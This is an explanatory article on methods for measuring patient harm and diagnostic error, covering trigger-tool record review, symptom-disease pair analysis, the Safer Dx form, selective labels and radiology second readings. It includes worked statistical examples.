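Unlike autopsies, which cover only patients who died, medical records cover every hospital patient, but reading them in full is slow. Trigger tools shorten the work by giving reviewers a list of clues to look for, such as an antidote, a sudden drop in the blood count or a return to the operating room. A clue shows only that something may have gone wrong, so the reviewer reads the nearby notes to find out whether care harmed the patient.

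Jick introduced the idea of triggers in 1974, according to *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events* (Griffin and Resar, 2009). The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit, later tested triggers in hundreds of hospitals and in 2003 combined them into a single tool for all adult inpatients.

### From a sample of records to a rate

Every two weeks, a hospital using the tool draws ten records at random from adults who stayed at least 24 hours, leaving out psychiatric and rehabilitation patients. The patients must have gone home more than 30 days earlier, because a return within 30 days is a trigger. Two reviewers, often nurses, read the records separately and check them against 53 triggers in six groups. The general and medication triggers apply to everyone, and the rest apply only to patients who had surgery, gave birth, or were treated in intensive care or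 the emergency department.

Reviewers spend at most 20 minutes on a record, however long it is. They start with the discharge codes and the discharge summary, then turn to medicines, laboratory results and notes. IHI set the limit because people testing the tool tended to pick short, easy records, which biased the sample. As a result, reviewers miss some events in long records.

Griffin and Resar define harm as unintended physical injury from medical care that requires further monitoring, treatment or hospitalization, or that results in death. A test showing that a patient's blood clots far too slowly is a trigger, but reviewers record an adverse event only if the patient bled or was otherwise injured. They do not assess whether better care would have prevented the injury, a judgment that reviewers make very inconsistently.

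They also leave out harm from not giving a patient a needed treatment. A brain bleed in a patient taking a blood thinner counts, but a stroke in a patient whose high blood pressure nobody treated does not. Most missed diagnoses are left out for the same reason.

Reviewers place each event in one of five categories adapted from a scheme for medication errors. IHI dropped the scheme's categories A to D, which covered errors and hazards that did no harm.

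| Category | Harm to the patient |
|---|---|
| E | Temporary, and needed treatment |
| F | Temporary, and caused or prolonged a hospital stay |
| G | Permanent |
| H | Needed treatment, usually within an hour, to keep the patient alive |
| I | Contributed to death |

The two reviewers then compare their findings and agree on a list. A physician reviews the list with them and makes the final decision, but does not normally read the records. Griffin and Resar estimate that a single reviewer catches about 75% of the events. Two would catch 94% if they missed events independently, but both are likely to miss an event that is vaguely described.

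One of IHI's training records is for a 51-year-old woman admitted with an ovarian cyst. Reviewers usually spot four triggers: a blood transfusion, a sharp fall in her red blood cells, a complication of a procedure and a drug for nausea. The notes show that a large hematoma (a pool of blood in the tissue) formed after her operation and kept her in hospital longer, which makes it a category F event. She also had nausea for about two days, a category E event. The hematoma counts even if the surgeon did nothing wrong and had warned her of the risk. The nausea is more debatable, because one or two bouts that respond to treatment do not count and each hospital has to decide how much nausea does.

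The main result is a rate:

adverse events per 1,000 patient-days = (events found / total days the sampled patients spent in hospital) × 1,000

If ten patients spend a total of 48 days in hospital and have four adverse events, the rate is 83 per 1,000 patient-days. With the same underlying risk, the next sample could by chance have anywhere from one to eight events, a rate of 21 to 167. Griffin and Resar therefore advise hospitals to collect at least 12 samples before drawing conclusions. They also advise against comparing hospitals, because reviewers differ in skill.

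Even within one hospital, a trend can be hard to interpret. Missouri Baptist Medical Center in St Louis reported over 90 events per 1,000 patient-days in 2004, 29.1 in 2005 and 20.5 in 2007. It kept the same reviewers throughout, so a change of reviewers can't explain the fall. But reviewers' views of what counts as harm can shift over time, and a fall of two thirds in one year is large enough to raise the suspicion that theirs did. A new team could have tested this by re-reading some of the 2004 records.

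### Three counts of the same 795 admissions

*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of finding harm in 795 randomly chosen admissions from October 2004 at three large US hospitals with well-developed safety programmes. One team of reviewers applied the trigger tool at all three hospitals. The researchers also collected the events that staff had reported voluntarily, and ran the Patient Safety Indicators, a US government method that searches discharge codes for signs of harm.

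At one hospital, a physician-led team also reviewed all of each patient's records, including those from outside the sampled stay. Their review was the reference standard for judging how well each method identified patients with at least one adverse event.

| Method | Events found | Events in categories F to I | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger tool | 354 | 150 | 94.9% | 100% |
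| Patient Safety Indicators | 35 | 12 | 5.8% | 98.5% |
| Voluntary staff reports | 4 | 4 | 0% | 100% |

The researchers counted 393 events in all, and 33.2% of the admissions had at least one. The gap between the methods is just as wide without category E, so minor injuries do not explain it. Staff had reported none of the 22 events in categories H and I.

The three counts add up to 393, so either no two methods found the same event or the researchers credited each event to only one method, in which case the figures of 35 and 4 could be too low. The sensitivities support the same conclusion as the counts, though, and staff at the hospital with the fuller review had reported nothing.

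All the researchers had ties to IHI, which paid for part of the study, and they used IHI's definition of harm. That definition suits the trigger tool and includes many injuries that hospital staff may see no reason to report. The results also suggest that the 20-minute limit matters, because patients with an adverse event stayed 7.7 days on average and the others 3.5 days, so the patients most likely to have been harmed tend to have the longest records.

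### Larger counts

Two later projects used similar methods on larger or more representative groups. *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (2023), a study led by Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, covered a random sample of 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. Nurses used triggers to look for possible adverse events, and physicians confirmed them. At least one adverse event occurred in 23.6% of admissions. The physicians judged 222 of the 978 events (22.7%) preventable.

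The Office of Inspector General (OIG) at the US Department of Health and Human Services has counted harm to Medicare patients twice. For the second count, OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022), reviewers screened the records of 770 randomly chosen patients who left hospital in October 2018, and physicians then assessed the flagged admissions. They found that 25% of patients had been harmed. Of all patients, 12% had suffered something serious, such as a longer stay or permanent injury, and the rest of those harmed had only temporary harm that needed treatment. ACP Hospitalist's *One-quarter of hospitalized Medicare patients experienced harm, government report finds* (2022) reports that reviewers thought 43% of the events were preventable.

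| Patients | Share harmed |
|---|---|
| New York hospitals, 1984 (Harvard study) | 3.7% |
| Three large US hospitals, October 2004 | 33.2% |
| Medicare patients, October 2008 | 27% |
| Medicare patients, October 2018 | 25% |
| 11 Massachusetts hospitals, 2018 | 23.6% |

The Harvard figure is lower partly because its researchers did not count the mildest injuries. But the inspector general's 12% also excludes the mildest harm and is still three times as high. The greater age of Medicare patients may explain part of that gap, as may the fact that hospital patients in general have become sicker since 1984, according to Classen and colleagues.

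The fall from 27% to 25% between the two Medicare counts could easily be chance, because a sample of 770 has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Chance is a less likely explanation for the difference between the shares judged preventable, 43% and 22.7%. The patients differed, but the reviewers may also have judged preventability differently.

Trigger tools also work in general practice, although the evidence is thinner. *Potential value of patient record review to assess and improve patient safety* (Madden, Lydon and colleagues, 2018) covers 15 studies of record review in general practice, six of which used triggers. Reviewers found an average of 12.6 safety incidents per 100 records, with a range of 2.3 to 26.5. Some studies also counted incidents that could have caused harm but did not. Only six of the 15 reported how far reviewers agreed.

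### Why staff report so little, and what reports are good for

The inspector general's staff also checked whether hospitals had known about the harm. They asked about 266 of the events from October 2018, and 154 hospitals replied. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), 49% of the events were missing from the hospitals' reporting and surveillance systems and the answer was unclear for another 16%, so hospitals had definitely recorded only about 35%. Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) treats the 49% as an improvement on the 86% that the inspector general reported in 2012. But the two figures are not strictly comparable, because the newer one also counts an event as recorded if another surveillance system picked it up.

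In 46% of the missed events, staff had not considered the outcome to be harm, according to OPEN MINDS's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*. So in nearly a quarter of all the events, hospital staff disagreed with the inspector general's reviewers about what counts as harm. For example, bleeding is a known risk of surgery, so a nurse might treat a hematoma like the woman's, write it in the notes and not think of it as an incident. Madden and colleagues add that investigations triggered by a case of severe harm can have unpleasant consequences for the doctors involved, which gives them a reason to keep quiet.

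Griffin and Resar cite estimates that staff report 10 to 20% of errors, and that 90 to 95% of the reported errors hurt no one. At those rates, 1,000 errors would produce 100 to 200 reports, of which only 5 to 20 would concern an injury. Voluntary reports are therefore a very poor measure of how much harm occurs.

Staff reports are much better than the trigger tool at revealing near misses, which reviewers using the tool do not count. If a pharmacist stops a prescription because of an allergy, the patient's record may show nothing unusual, but the pharmacist can report the error and explain its cause, such as an allergy warning that did not appear on the doctor's screen. Reports can also reveal new hazards. IHI chose its triggers to find common kinds of harm, so an unexpected fault in a new infusion pump may match none of them, but a nurse can describe the fault the same day.

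More reports can also be a sign of safer care. Patient Safety Solutions' *Using IHI's Global Trigger Tool*, a 2007 newsletter, argues that a rise in reports usually means hospitals have become better at noticing incidents. If staff make 1,000 errors one year and report 10% of them, then make 800 the next year and report 20%, reports rise from 100 to 160 although errors have fallen by a fifth. Reports would also rise to 160 if staff made 1,600 errors and still reported 10%. A hospital needs a separate measure, such as regular record reviews, to tell which has happened.

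### What the record leaves out

Like the Harvard reviewers, people using trigger tools can find only what somebody wrote down. In *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues (2009) collected studies that compared medical records with what clinicians did, as shown by observers, recordings or standardized patients.

In the largest study, observers watched more than 4,000 visits to family doctors in Ohio. The records included a median of 60% of what the observers saw the doctors do, ranging from 8% for advice on diet to 92% for laboratory tests. Another study found a median of 83%, but it covered only 51 recorded consultations with three paediatricians. When doctors saw standardized patients (actors playing patients), the records included 70% of the necessary care that the doctors had given, but also listed some actions that the actors said had not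 taken place.

In a study of English GPs, the researchers compared recordings of consultations with both the notes and patients' own accounts:

| What the GP did | Shown in the notes | Reported by the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Measured blood pressure | 83% | 100% |
| Asked about smoking | 31% | 74% |
| Asked about alcohol | 29% | 75% |

Patients were a better source than the notes on all three, especially on conversations. However, Hrisos and colleagues searched the literature only up to 2004, and computerized records may contain more than older records did.

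These gaps can make an error count too high or too low. Suppose GPs ask 40 of 100 patients about smoking, and the notes mention it for 31% of the 40, or about 12. A reviewer who treats unrecorded questions as unasked will count about 88 omissions when there were 60. But the reviewer will undercount injuries, because a patient who feels dizzy on a new drug and tells nobody leaves no trigger in the record.

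The same gap affects the sensitivity of 94.9% in the study by Classen and colleagues, because their reference standard was also a review of files. If, for illustration, the files described only 60% of the injuries, reviewers using the trigger tool would have caught about 57% of all injuries. None of these studies measured how often notes leave out injuries. Classen and colleagues accept that the true rate of harm is probably higher than theirs, because researchers who observe care directly find more adverse events.

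### Automated review

Computers can search every record instead of 20 a month. Classen was already using electronic triggers in the early 1990s, and Griffin and Resar note that triggers for medicines and laboratory results are easy to automate. Bates told Medscape in 2023 that hospitals could now use electronic tools to measure harm for all patients, according to CRICO's *Adverse Events Reported in One Quarter of Inpatient Admissions*.

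Searching every record removes the chance variation between small samples, but not errors in the automated search. Classen and colleagues also tested a broader automated search of discharge codes, the Utah/Missouri classification, which had a sensitivity of 46.6% and a specificity of 90.1%. If a third of patients suffered harm, the search would flag about 22% of all patients, and roughly three in ten of those flags would be false alarms. The Rogan-Gladen correction would recover the true rate of harm if the sensitivity and specificity figures were right.

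The correction would be almost useless for the Patient Safety Indicators. Their sensitivity and specificity add up to only 1.043, so the correction divides by 0.043. If a third of patients suffered harm, the indicators would flag 2.9% of all patients. Assuming a specificity of 98% instead of 98.5% would lower the corrected rate from 33% to 24%, and assuming 99% would raise it to 40%.

Codes and laboratory values also leave out much of what staff write in their notes. Over-sedation, for example, may appear only as a remark that a patient was too drowsy for therapy. A language model can search for such remarks, but researchers would need to test its accuracy as they would for any other LLM judge. Even a perfect score on records that human reviewers have already judged would show only that the model reads the notes as well as people do. Finding injuries missing from the notes would require asking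 patients or observing their care.

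## Using what happens to patients later to find missed diagnoses

In 2013 a 52-year-old man went to an emergency department because he felt dizzy. The doctors decided the cause was harmless, as it usually is, and sent him home. Days later he had a stroke that left him unable to work or drive. The next month his 53-year-old brother went to a different emergency department with the same symptoms and was also reassured. His family insisted on a closer look, and doctors found a stroke early enough to prevent any disability. The Armstrong Institute, a patient safety centre at Johns Hopkins, told the brothers' story in a 2016 blog post, *Common Symptoms, Uncommon Causes*.

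A reviewer with only the notes from the first man's first visit might well have found nothing wrong. His stroke a few days later revealed the mistake. Hospitals and insurers record both first visits like his and later visits for stroke, so researchers can search very large numbers of records for the same sequence without reading any notes.

### Pairing a symptom with a disease

Liberman and Newman-Toker (2018) turned this idea into a method in *Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error (SPADE)*. Researchers pick a symptom and a dangerous disease that doctors could plausibly miss in patients with that symptom. For example, dizziness can be the only early sign of a minor stroke. A patient whose minor stroke goes untreated has a much higher risk of a major one over the next 30 days, and the extra risk fades by about 90 days. If doctors are mistaking minor strokes for ear trouble and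 sending the patients home, major strokes should cluster soon after those visits.

Researchers can then start with patients who have the disease and look back at their earlier visits. Among about 190,000 patients in one dataset who were admitted with a stroke, more than expected had recently been sent home from an emergency department with a diagnosis of "benign" dizziness, and those visits were concentrated in the last days before the stroke. Visits for abdominal or back pain showed no such pattern. If stroke patients simply visited emergency departments more often than other people, visits for pain would have risen too.

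Researchers can test a suspected missed diagnosis by tracking what happens to patients after they seek care for a symptom. Among about 30,000 people sent home after their dizziness was judged harmless, daily stroke admissions rose shortly after the visit and then fell back. Heart attacks stayed at a low, steady rate, so the dizzy patients were not just generally unwell.

The last step is to subtract the strokes that would have happened anyway. Suppose hospitals send 10,000 dizzy patients home and 30 have a stroke within 30 days. If 8 strokes would be expected among 10,000 similar people over the same period, the excess is 22, or 0.22% of the patients.

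The timing of the extra strokes matters as well as the total. Twenty-two in the first ten days would be consistent with doctors having missed minor strokes, while the same number spread evenly over the month would suggest that the dizzy patients had worse arteries than the comparison group.

Chance alone could easily have produced from 20 to 43 strokes instead of 30, which would put the excess between 12 and 35. Liberman and Newman-Toker recommend at least 50 to 100 such events, which would take roughly 17,000 to 33,000 patients at this rate. The method cannot rate individual doctors, because a doctor who sends 200 dizzy patients home in a year would expect fewer than one stroke among them.

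Even with enough patients, the 22 are a statistical surplus, and nobody can say which 22 of the 30 patients they were. The figure also doesn't show that a careful doctor would have done better. Liberman and Newman-Toker use a US National Academy of Medicine definition that counts any failure to reach an accurate and timely explanation as a diagnostic error, even if nobody could have avoided it.

The figure also leaves out most missed diagnoses. Fewer than 20% of people with a minor stroke or a warning attack have a major stroke within 90 days, so Liberman and Newman-Toker expect at least five missed diagnoses for every one that is followed by an admission. The 22 strokes would then imply at least 110 errors, or 1.1% of the patients. But the multiplier of five comes from other studies, and if the true risk of a major stroke were 10%, the 22 strokes would imply 220 errors.

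### Strokes that began after the visit

Kerber, Sangha and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative Incidence of Stroke Disability and Mortality Following Emergency Department Discharge*, followed 77,315 adults whom Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Southern California sent home after a visit for dizziness. Within 30 days 94 of them (0.12%) went into hospital with a stroke, and 33 of those died or could not go straight home afterwards. The published running totals show when the strokes happened:

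| Days after the visit | Strokes | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 26 | 13 |
| 3 to 7 | 32 | 6.4 |
| 8 to 14 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 15 to 30 | 26 | 1.6 |

The daily number of strokes is higher in the first week, then settles at about 1.6. At that rate there would be 47 strokes over 30 days. Subtracting these from the total leaves an excess of 47, or 0.06% of the patients, so on this calculation half of the strokes were unrelated to a missed diagnosis.

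The estimated number of excess strokes depends heavily on the comparison group. Researchers in Ontario followed 41,794 patients sent home with a diagnosis of inner-ear trouble, 76 of whom later had a stroke, according to Relias Media's *Isolated Dizziness and Vertigo Are Rarely Caused by Stroke*. Their 30-day stroke risk was 9.3 times that of patients sent home with kidney stones. The researchers matched the two groups statistically, according to HealthDay's *Low Risk of Stroke After Peripheral Vestibular Disorder* (2015). At that ratio, only about 11% of the strokes would have happened anyway. Applying that percentage to the Californian patients would give an excess of 84 strokes instead of 47.

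Both baselines have faults. Some missed strokes probably still show up in the third and fourth weeks, which would make the later daily rate too high a baseline. Kidney-stone patients may have healthier blood vessels than dizzy patients in ways the matching did not capture, which would make their stroke rate too low a baseline.

Kerber and colleagues think that truly missed strokes are rarer than any of these counts suggest. High blood pressure or diabetes can cause a harmless dizzy spell and then, two weeks later, a stroke that was not there for the doctor to find. Scans support them to some extent. Strokes that cause dizziness usually occur at the back of the brain, but only 38 of the 94 patients had one there, while 52 had one at the front. (The paper's abstract says 55.)

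They also object to estimates that start from stroke patients. A report for AHRQ estimated that doctors initially miss up to 40% of strokes with dizziness. That figure and the one patient in 830 could both be true. If doctors had recognised 33 strokes among the dizzy patients in the worked example and missed 22, they would have missed 40% of the strokes but been wrong about only 0.22% of the people they sent home.

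Kerber and colleagues call the first way of counting misleading for setting priorities, because a hospital has to decide what to do with every dizzy patient, not only those who turn out to have had a stroke. In their population, even a test with 98% sensitivity and 99% specificity would produce 25 false alarms for each stroke it detected. That is a good argument against testing everyone, but it is irrelevant to how well doctors recognise strokes. The 40% is the right kind of figure for measuring that, however rough it may be.

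### Looking back from ten emergencies

In *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025) studied 302,837 hospital admissions of older Americans on Medicare for one of ten emergencies, including heart attack, stroke, meningitis and a clot in the lung. In 4.5% of cases, an emergency department had sent the patient home within the previous nine days.

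Some of those earlier visits would have been for unrelated problems, such as a sprained wrist. To estimate how many, the researchers picked random dates for other Medicare patients with similar health risks and found that 1.2% had gone home from an emergency department in the nine days before their date. Subtracting this left 3.2% (figures are rounded). Unlike SPADE's designers, the researchers counted earlier visits with any diagnosis, because serious diseases can have unusual symptoms.

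The rate was 2.1% for bleeding in the brain, 10.9% for meningitis and 15.6% for an abscess in the spine, although there were only 395 spinal cases. Looking back 14 days raised the overall rate to 4.0%, and looking back 30 days raised it to 5.3%. A longer window catches slower diseases but also includes more visits from before the disease began. Lin and colleagues call all these cases "potential" errors because insurance claims do not show what the doctor saw.

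*Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department* (Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues, 2014) also looked back from stroke admissions. Lin and colleagues report that 12.7% of those patients had earlier gone home with some other diagnosis. The comparable figure in the Medicare data was 9.7%, and subtracting background visits lowers it by 4.0 points.

Comparing death rates in claims data between patients who were first sent home and those admitted straight away probably understates the harm from missed diagnoses, because doctors seem to miss mild cases more often than severe ones. Across all ten conditions, 15.7% of the patients sent home first died within 30 days, against 14.9% of those admitted straight away. For bleeding in the brain, however, the patients sent home first died less often (31.5% against 37.5%). Being sent home is very unlikely to have helped them, so their bleeds were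 probably milder to begin with.

### Patients who return somewhere else, or never

If an ambulance had taken the first dizzy man to a different hospital when he had his stroke, the original hospital would have had no record of it. Counting only patients who returned to Kaiser's own hospitals would have missed 20 of the 94 strokes in its patients, including 11 of the 33 most serious. Those 20 were found only through insurance claims from hospitals outside the network.

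Misdiagnosed patients may be especially likely to seek further care at a different hospital. Liberman and Newman-Toker cite a study of five health systems in which 25% of patients who returned to an emergency department chose a different one. In another study, of patients whose doctors had missed a brain haemorrhage, the figure was 37%. Liberman and Newman-Toker argue that a hospital with incomplete data can still track its own trend. That works only if the share of patients who go elsewhere stays the same. A hospital whose reputation is getting worse might see fewer patients return even if its doctors miss just as many diagnoses.

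Some patients die before they can return anywhere. In California, adding stroke deaths found only in the national death register raised the count from 94 to 98.

Other diseases produce no hump. Untreated diabetes, for example, causes damage slowly, so complications do not cluster after the visit at which a doctor missed it. Cancer and tuberculosis fall in between, and Liberman and Newman-Toker suggest looking for broader patterns, such as a rise in GP visits in the six months before a cancer diagnosis.

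They also acknowledge that nobody has validated SPADE against an independent reference standard. They think the most convincing check would be to train doctors or give them a better test and see whether the hump shrinks. Medical records would be a poor reference standard, because doctors who miss a stroke often fail to record the examination that would have revealed it.

### Searching for returns, then reading the notes

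One compromise is to have a computer find suspicious cases and people judge them. Hospital reviewers already use triggers to look for injuries. A diagnostic trigger is an event that often follows a missed diagnosis, such as an unplanned return visit.

Researchers at a large Veterans Affairs clinic network searched for primary care visits followed by an unexpected hospital stay or return visit. They selected 886 of these and added 414 visits without either event. At least two reviewers independently judged whether the doctor had missed an opportunity to make the diagnosis. They reached only fair agreement despite extensive training.

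The team therefore designed a form, the Safer Dx Instrument, which Al-Mutairi, Meyer and colleagues (2016) describe in *Accuracy of the Safer Dx Instrument to Identify Diagnostic Errors*. Reviewers use a six-point scale to rate eleven statements about the case, such as whether the recorded history pointed to another diagnosis that the doctor did not consider, whether anyone acted on the warning signs, and whether the final diagnosis was among the possibilities listed at the first visit. They then rate a twelfth statement, that there was an error, and any answer on the "agree" side counts as an error.

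To test the form, a physician used it on 389 of the earlier records without knowing what the earlier reviewers had decided. Those reviewers had found errors in 129 of the records. The physician caught 71% of these errors and found no error in 90% of the other records, so there were about 91 errors caught, 38 missed and 26 false alarms. A second physician used the form on 30 records and agreed with the first on 83% of them.

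The form looks less useful for ordinary visits. A third of the test records contained an error. If only 5% did, nearly three quarters of the flags would be false alarms at the same sensitivity and specificity. Al-Mutairi and colleagues therefore recommend using the form after a trigger has picked out risky cases, and having other clinicians check the results.

The form also doesn't control for hindsight. The physician read up to a year of later notes, and several of the form's statements mention the final diagnosis, so a reviewer has to know that diagnosis before filling it in. The earlier reviewers judged the same records, so both they and the physician would have missed any mistake that no one wrote down.

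Reviewers can estimate how many errors the triggers miss only by also reading a sample of the visits that no trigger flagged. In a hypothetical clinic with 100,000 visits, triggers flag 2,000, and reviewers find errors in 400 of them, or 20%. They also read 400 of the other 98,000 records and find 8 errors, or 2%. That rate implies about 1,960 errors among the unflagged visits, nearly five times as many as the triggers found. Because that estimate rests on only 8 cases, the true number could be anywhere from about 850 to 3,800. Mahajan, Singh and colleagues, in *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers*, warn that triggers identify only "a narrow spectrum" of errors.

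### Starting from patients who died or became very ill

Early research drew on malpractice claims and on cases that hospital quality reviews had already identified, most of them serious, according to *Two decades of diagnostic safety research*. Auerbach and colleagues (2024) sampled more systematically. They reviewed the records of adults in US hospitals who had died or been moved to intensive care, and found diagnostic errors in a substantial minority. Such a sample can show which errors come before the worst outcomes, but not how often doctors err with patients in general.

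When reviewers look for missed diagnoses only among patients who died or needed intensive care, the share of records with errors depends on both how often doctors are wrong and how much harm their errors do. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients and misdiagnoses 100 of them. If 5% of the 900 correctly diagnosed patients and 20% of the 100 misdiagnosed patients die or need intensive care, reviewers will read 45 records without an error and 20 with one. They will find errors in 31% of these records, about three times the true rate of 10%. If only 10% of the misdiagnosed patients died or needed intensive care, reviewers would find errors in 18% of the records, although the doctors had made just as many.

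To separate the two, researchers need records of patients who did well. For *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, two internists reviewed the hospital stays of internal medicine patients with a revised Safer Dx form, and settled disagreements and unclear cases with senior colleagues. An error rate from patients like these should be closer to the general rate than one from patients who died or needed intensive care, though it still depends on what the notes contain.

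### When doctors decide whose diagnosis gets checked

With all these methods, the true diagnosis, or label, is known only for some patients, often because of the decision being studied. Economists and computer scientists call this problem selective labels. A doctor who suspects a heart attack orders tests that show whether the suspicion was right, but if the doctor suspects nothing and orders no tests, a missed heart attack is discovered only if the patient gets worse.

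If doctors test 200 of 1,000 patients with chest pain and find heart disease in 20 of them, the rate among the other 800 is still unknown. Some of the 800 may have it too, but the 10% rate among the tested patients may not apply to them, because doctors choose whom to test partly from things that never reach the record, such as a grey face.

In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a machine-learning model on emergency patients whom doctors had tested for blocked heart arteries. The model used the information available at the time to predict who would turn out to need treatment. Doctors had not tested some of the patients with a high predicted risk. The model might have been wrong about these patients, or the doctors might have had information that the model lacked.

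Many of these patients soon had serious heart trouble or died, which suggested that the doctors had not been relying on some better source of information. The researchers then compared emergency shifts on which doctors tested more patients with shifts on which they tested fewer. Patients do not choose their shift, so the two groups should be equally ill on average. High-risk patients fared better on the shifts with more testing, whereas low-risk patients gained little. Doctors were therefore testing too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones.

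In a hypothetical comparison, one kind of shift tests 300 of 1,000 high-risk patients and 40 die, while another tests 200 of 1,000 and 50 die. The extra 100 tests seem to have prevented 10 deaths. That inference holds only if the two sets of patients are alike and the shifts differ in no other way that affects survival. If the staff who order more tests are also better at treating heart attacks, their treatment accounts for some of the benefit. The result also describes the patients only as a group, so it does not show which of the untested people had blocked arteries.

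In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (2022), Chan, Gentzkow and Yu compared radiologists at VA hospitals, which assign chest X-rays to radiologists almost at random. They counted how often each radiologist diagnosed pneumonia, and how often patients the radiologist had cleared were diagnosed with it soon afterwards. Radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also tended to miss slightly more of it. They would have missed less if radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in caution, so some must have been better than others at reading the images.

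Random assignment makes it possible to say something even about mistakes that leave no trace. A radiologist's false alarms are the patients diagnosed, minus those who truly had pneumonia and whom the radiologist caught:

false alarms = diagnosed − (true cases − missed cases)

Suppose two radiologists each read 1,000 X-rays from the same stream of patients. The first diagnoses 60 cases and misses 20, and the second diagnoses 100 and misses 25. If both sets of X-rays contain the same number of true cases, the second radiologist must have raised 45 more false alarms than the first. But the number of true cases could be anywhere from 25 to 80, so the second radiologist could have raised anywhere from 45 to 100 false alarms. Narrowing that range requires a model of how radiologists decide, and the resulting estimate depends on how accurate the model is.

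Pneumonia that began after the X-ray raises both radiologists' counts of missed cases about equally, so it distorts the comparison between them much less than it distorts either count. Patients who later go to another hospital also distort the comparison much less than the counts, provided that both radiologists' patients are equally likely to do so.

The woman with the cough, whose GP wrongly diagnosed pneumonia, would never appear in a count of returning patients, because she got better. If patients were assigned to GPs at random, comparing her GP with a colleague could show that her GP diagnoses pneumonia too often, but most people choose their GP.

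## Second readings in radiology and pathology

X-rays and tissue slides remain available after the appointment, so a second expert can examine exactly what the first one saw. Researchers call a disagreement between the two experts a discrepancy. If the case has a single right answer, a discrepancy shows that at least one expert is wrong, but not which one. Agreement does not prove that they are right, because both may have made the same mistake.

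Radiologists learned how much they disagree in the late 1940s, when researchers compared four kinds of film for tuberculosis screening. Geijer and Geijer (2018), in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology*, recount that the results varied more from reader to reader than from film to film. Hospitals and researchers now organise second readings in four main ways:

| Design | What happens | Main source of bias |
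|---|---|---|
| Peer review of earlier reports | A radiologist reading a new scan also grades a colleague's report on the previous one | The reviewer has seen the report and may know its author |
| Independent double reading | Two experts read the same case without seeing each other's answer | Mistakes that both make look like correct answers |
| Second opinion on referral | A specialist re-reads the case when the patient changes hospital | The cases are harder than usual, and the specialist's answer often counts as the truth |
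| Consensus panel | Several experts agree on an answer, and researchers grade other experts against it | If the panel is wrong, anyone who was right counts as wrong |

### How an earlier report influences the reviewer

A second radiologist who has read "no fracture" in the original report has less reason to look for one. Geijer and Geijer cite a systematic review of 58 studies, covering about 388,000 CT scans in adults. Second radiologists disagreed with the original report on 7.7% of scans, including major disagreements on 2.4%. In the 43 studies where they had seen the original report, the rate of major disagreements was 2.0%. In the five studies where they had not, it was 12.1% (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 29.4%). Those five studies may have included harder cases, so the influence of the report may not explain the whole difference. A better test would be to give the same scans to two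 groups of radiologists and show the report to only one group.

Hindsight makes reviewers more likely to see signs of disease in earlier images. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites a 1993 study in which radiologists reread the earlier mammograms of women later diagnosed with breast cancer. They saw signs of cancer in 41% when they read the images blind and in 75% when they knew about the diagnosis.

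The same article puts radiologists' error rate at 3 to 5% in daily work and about 30% in retrospective studies. Hindsight may account for some of this gap, but the rate also depends on which scans are counted. If 130 of every 1,000 scans show disease and radiologists miss it in 30% of those, they are wrong about 39 scans, or about 4% of the total.

The discrepancy rate also depends heavily on how a discrepancy is defined. According to *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants disagreed with 14.5% of 993 urgent CT and MRI reports by trainees. The discrepancy was serious enough to affect the patient's treatment in 5.6%, and major in 1.8%.

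### RADPEER's low rates

The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs RADPEER, the main peer-review scheme for radiologists in the United States. Reviewers grade a colleague's earlier report while they have the old scan open for comparison. Under ACR's *Radpeer Data Dictionary*, a 1 means agreement, a 2 means an "understandable miss", and a 3 means a radiologist should have got the case right most of the time. An added letter shows whether the discrepancy is likely to matter clinically. Older versions also had a grade of 4.

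RADPEER reviewers seldom give a score other than 1. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* cites published studies of RADPEER that report discrepancies in 2.9 to 4.4% of cases, and describes a pilot programme that found them in only 0.7%. The pilot did not include CT or MRI, where reviewers find understandable misses more often. Reviewers' scoring habits also differ. At one institution, individual radiologists gave a 2 in between 0% and 7.3% of cases.

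Outside reviewers find more errors than internal reviewers do. The American Medical Foundation's *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review* (2013) reports significant errors in 3 to 4% of studies, up to ten times the rate from internal RADPEER reviews. The comparison probably leaves out minor misses, since RADPEER rates that include them are also around 3 to 4%. The foundation carries out external reviews itself, so it has an interest in this result, but it is plausible that radiologists are lenient with colleagues who will later grade them.

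Reviewers also disagree about the grades. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings*, 21 radiologists graded the same cases, and kappa (agreement beyond chance) was only 0.11. Health Imaging quotes the researchers, Bender and colleagues, as concluding that the scoring system "has little worth".

According to Radiology Business' *Why radiologists should think twice about RADPEER and consider nonrandom peer review*, Itri and colleagues argue that radiologists should stop choosing cases for review at random because this finds few mistakes to learn from. If 3% of reports contain an error, reviewers have to read about 100 to find three. Targeted review would teach radiologists more, but it cannot measure their overall error rate, just as autopsies requested only in doubtful cases cannot.

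### Specialists' second opinions

Discrepancies are much more common when a specialist hospital re-reads the scans of patients referred to it. Geijer and Geijer list a study in which a children's hospital had major disagreements with 22% of the original reports on 773 referred cases. In another study, paediatric radiologists checked 3,865 ordinary X-rays of children's limbs and found errors in 2.7%. Hospitals tend to refer their more complicated patients, so the 22% rate shouldn't be generalised to all reports.

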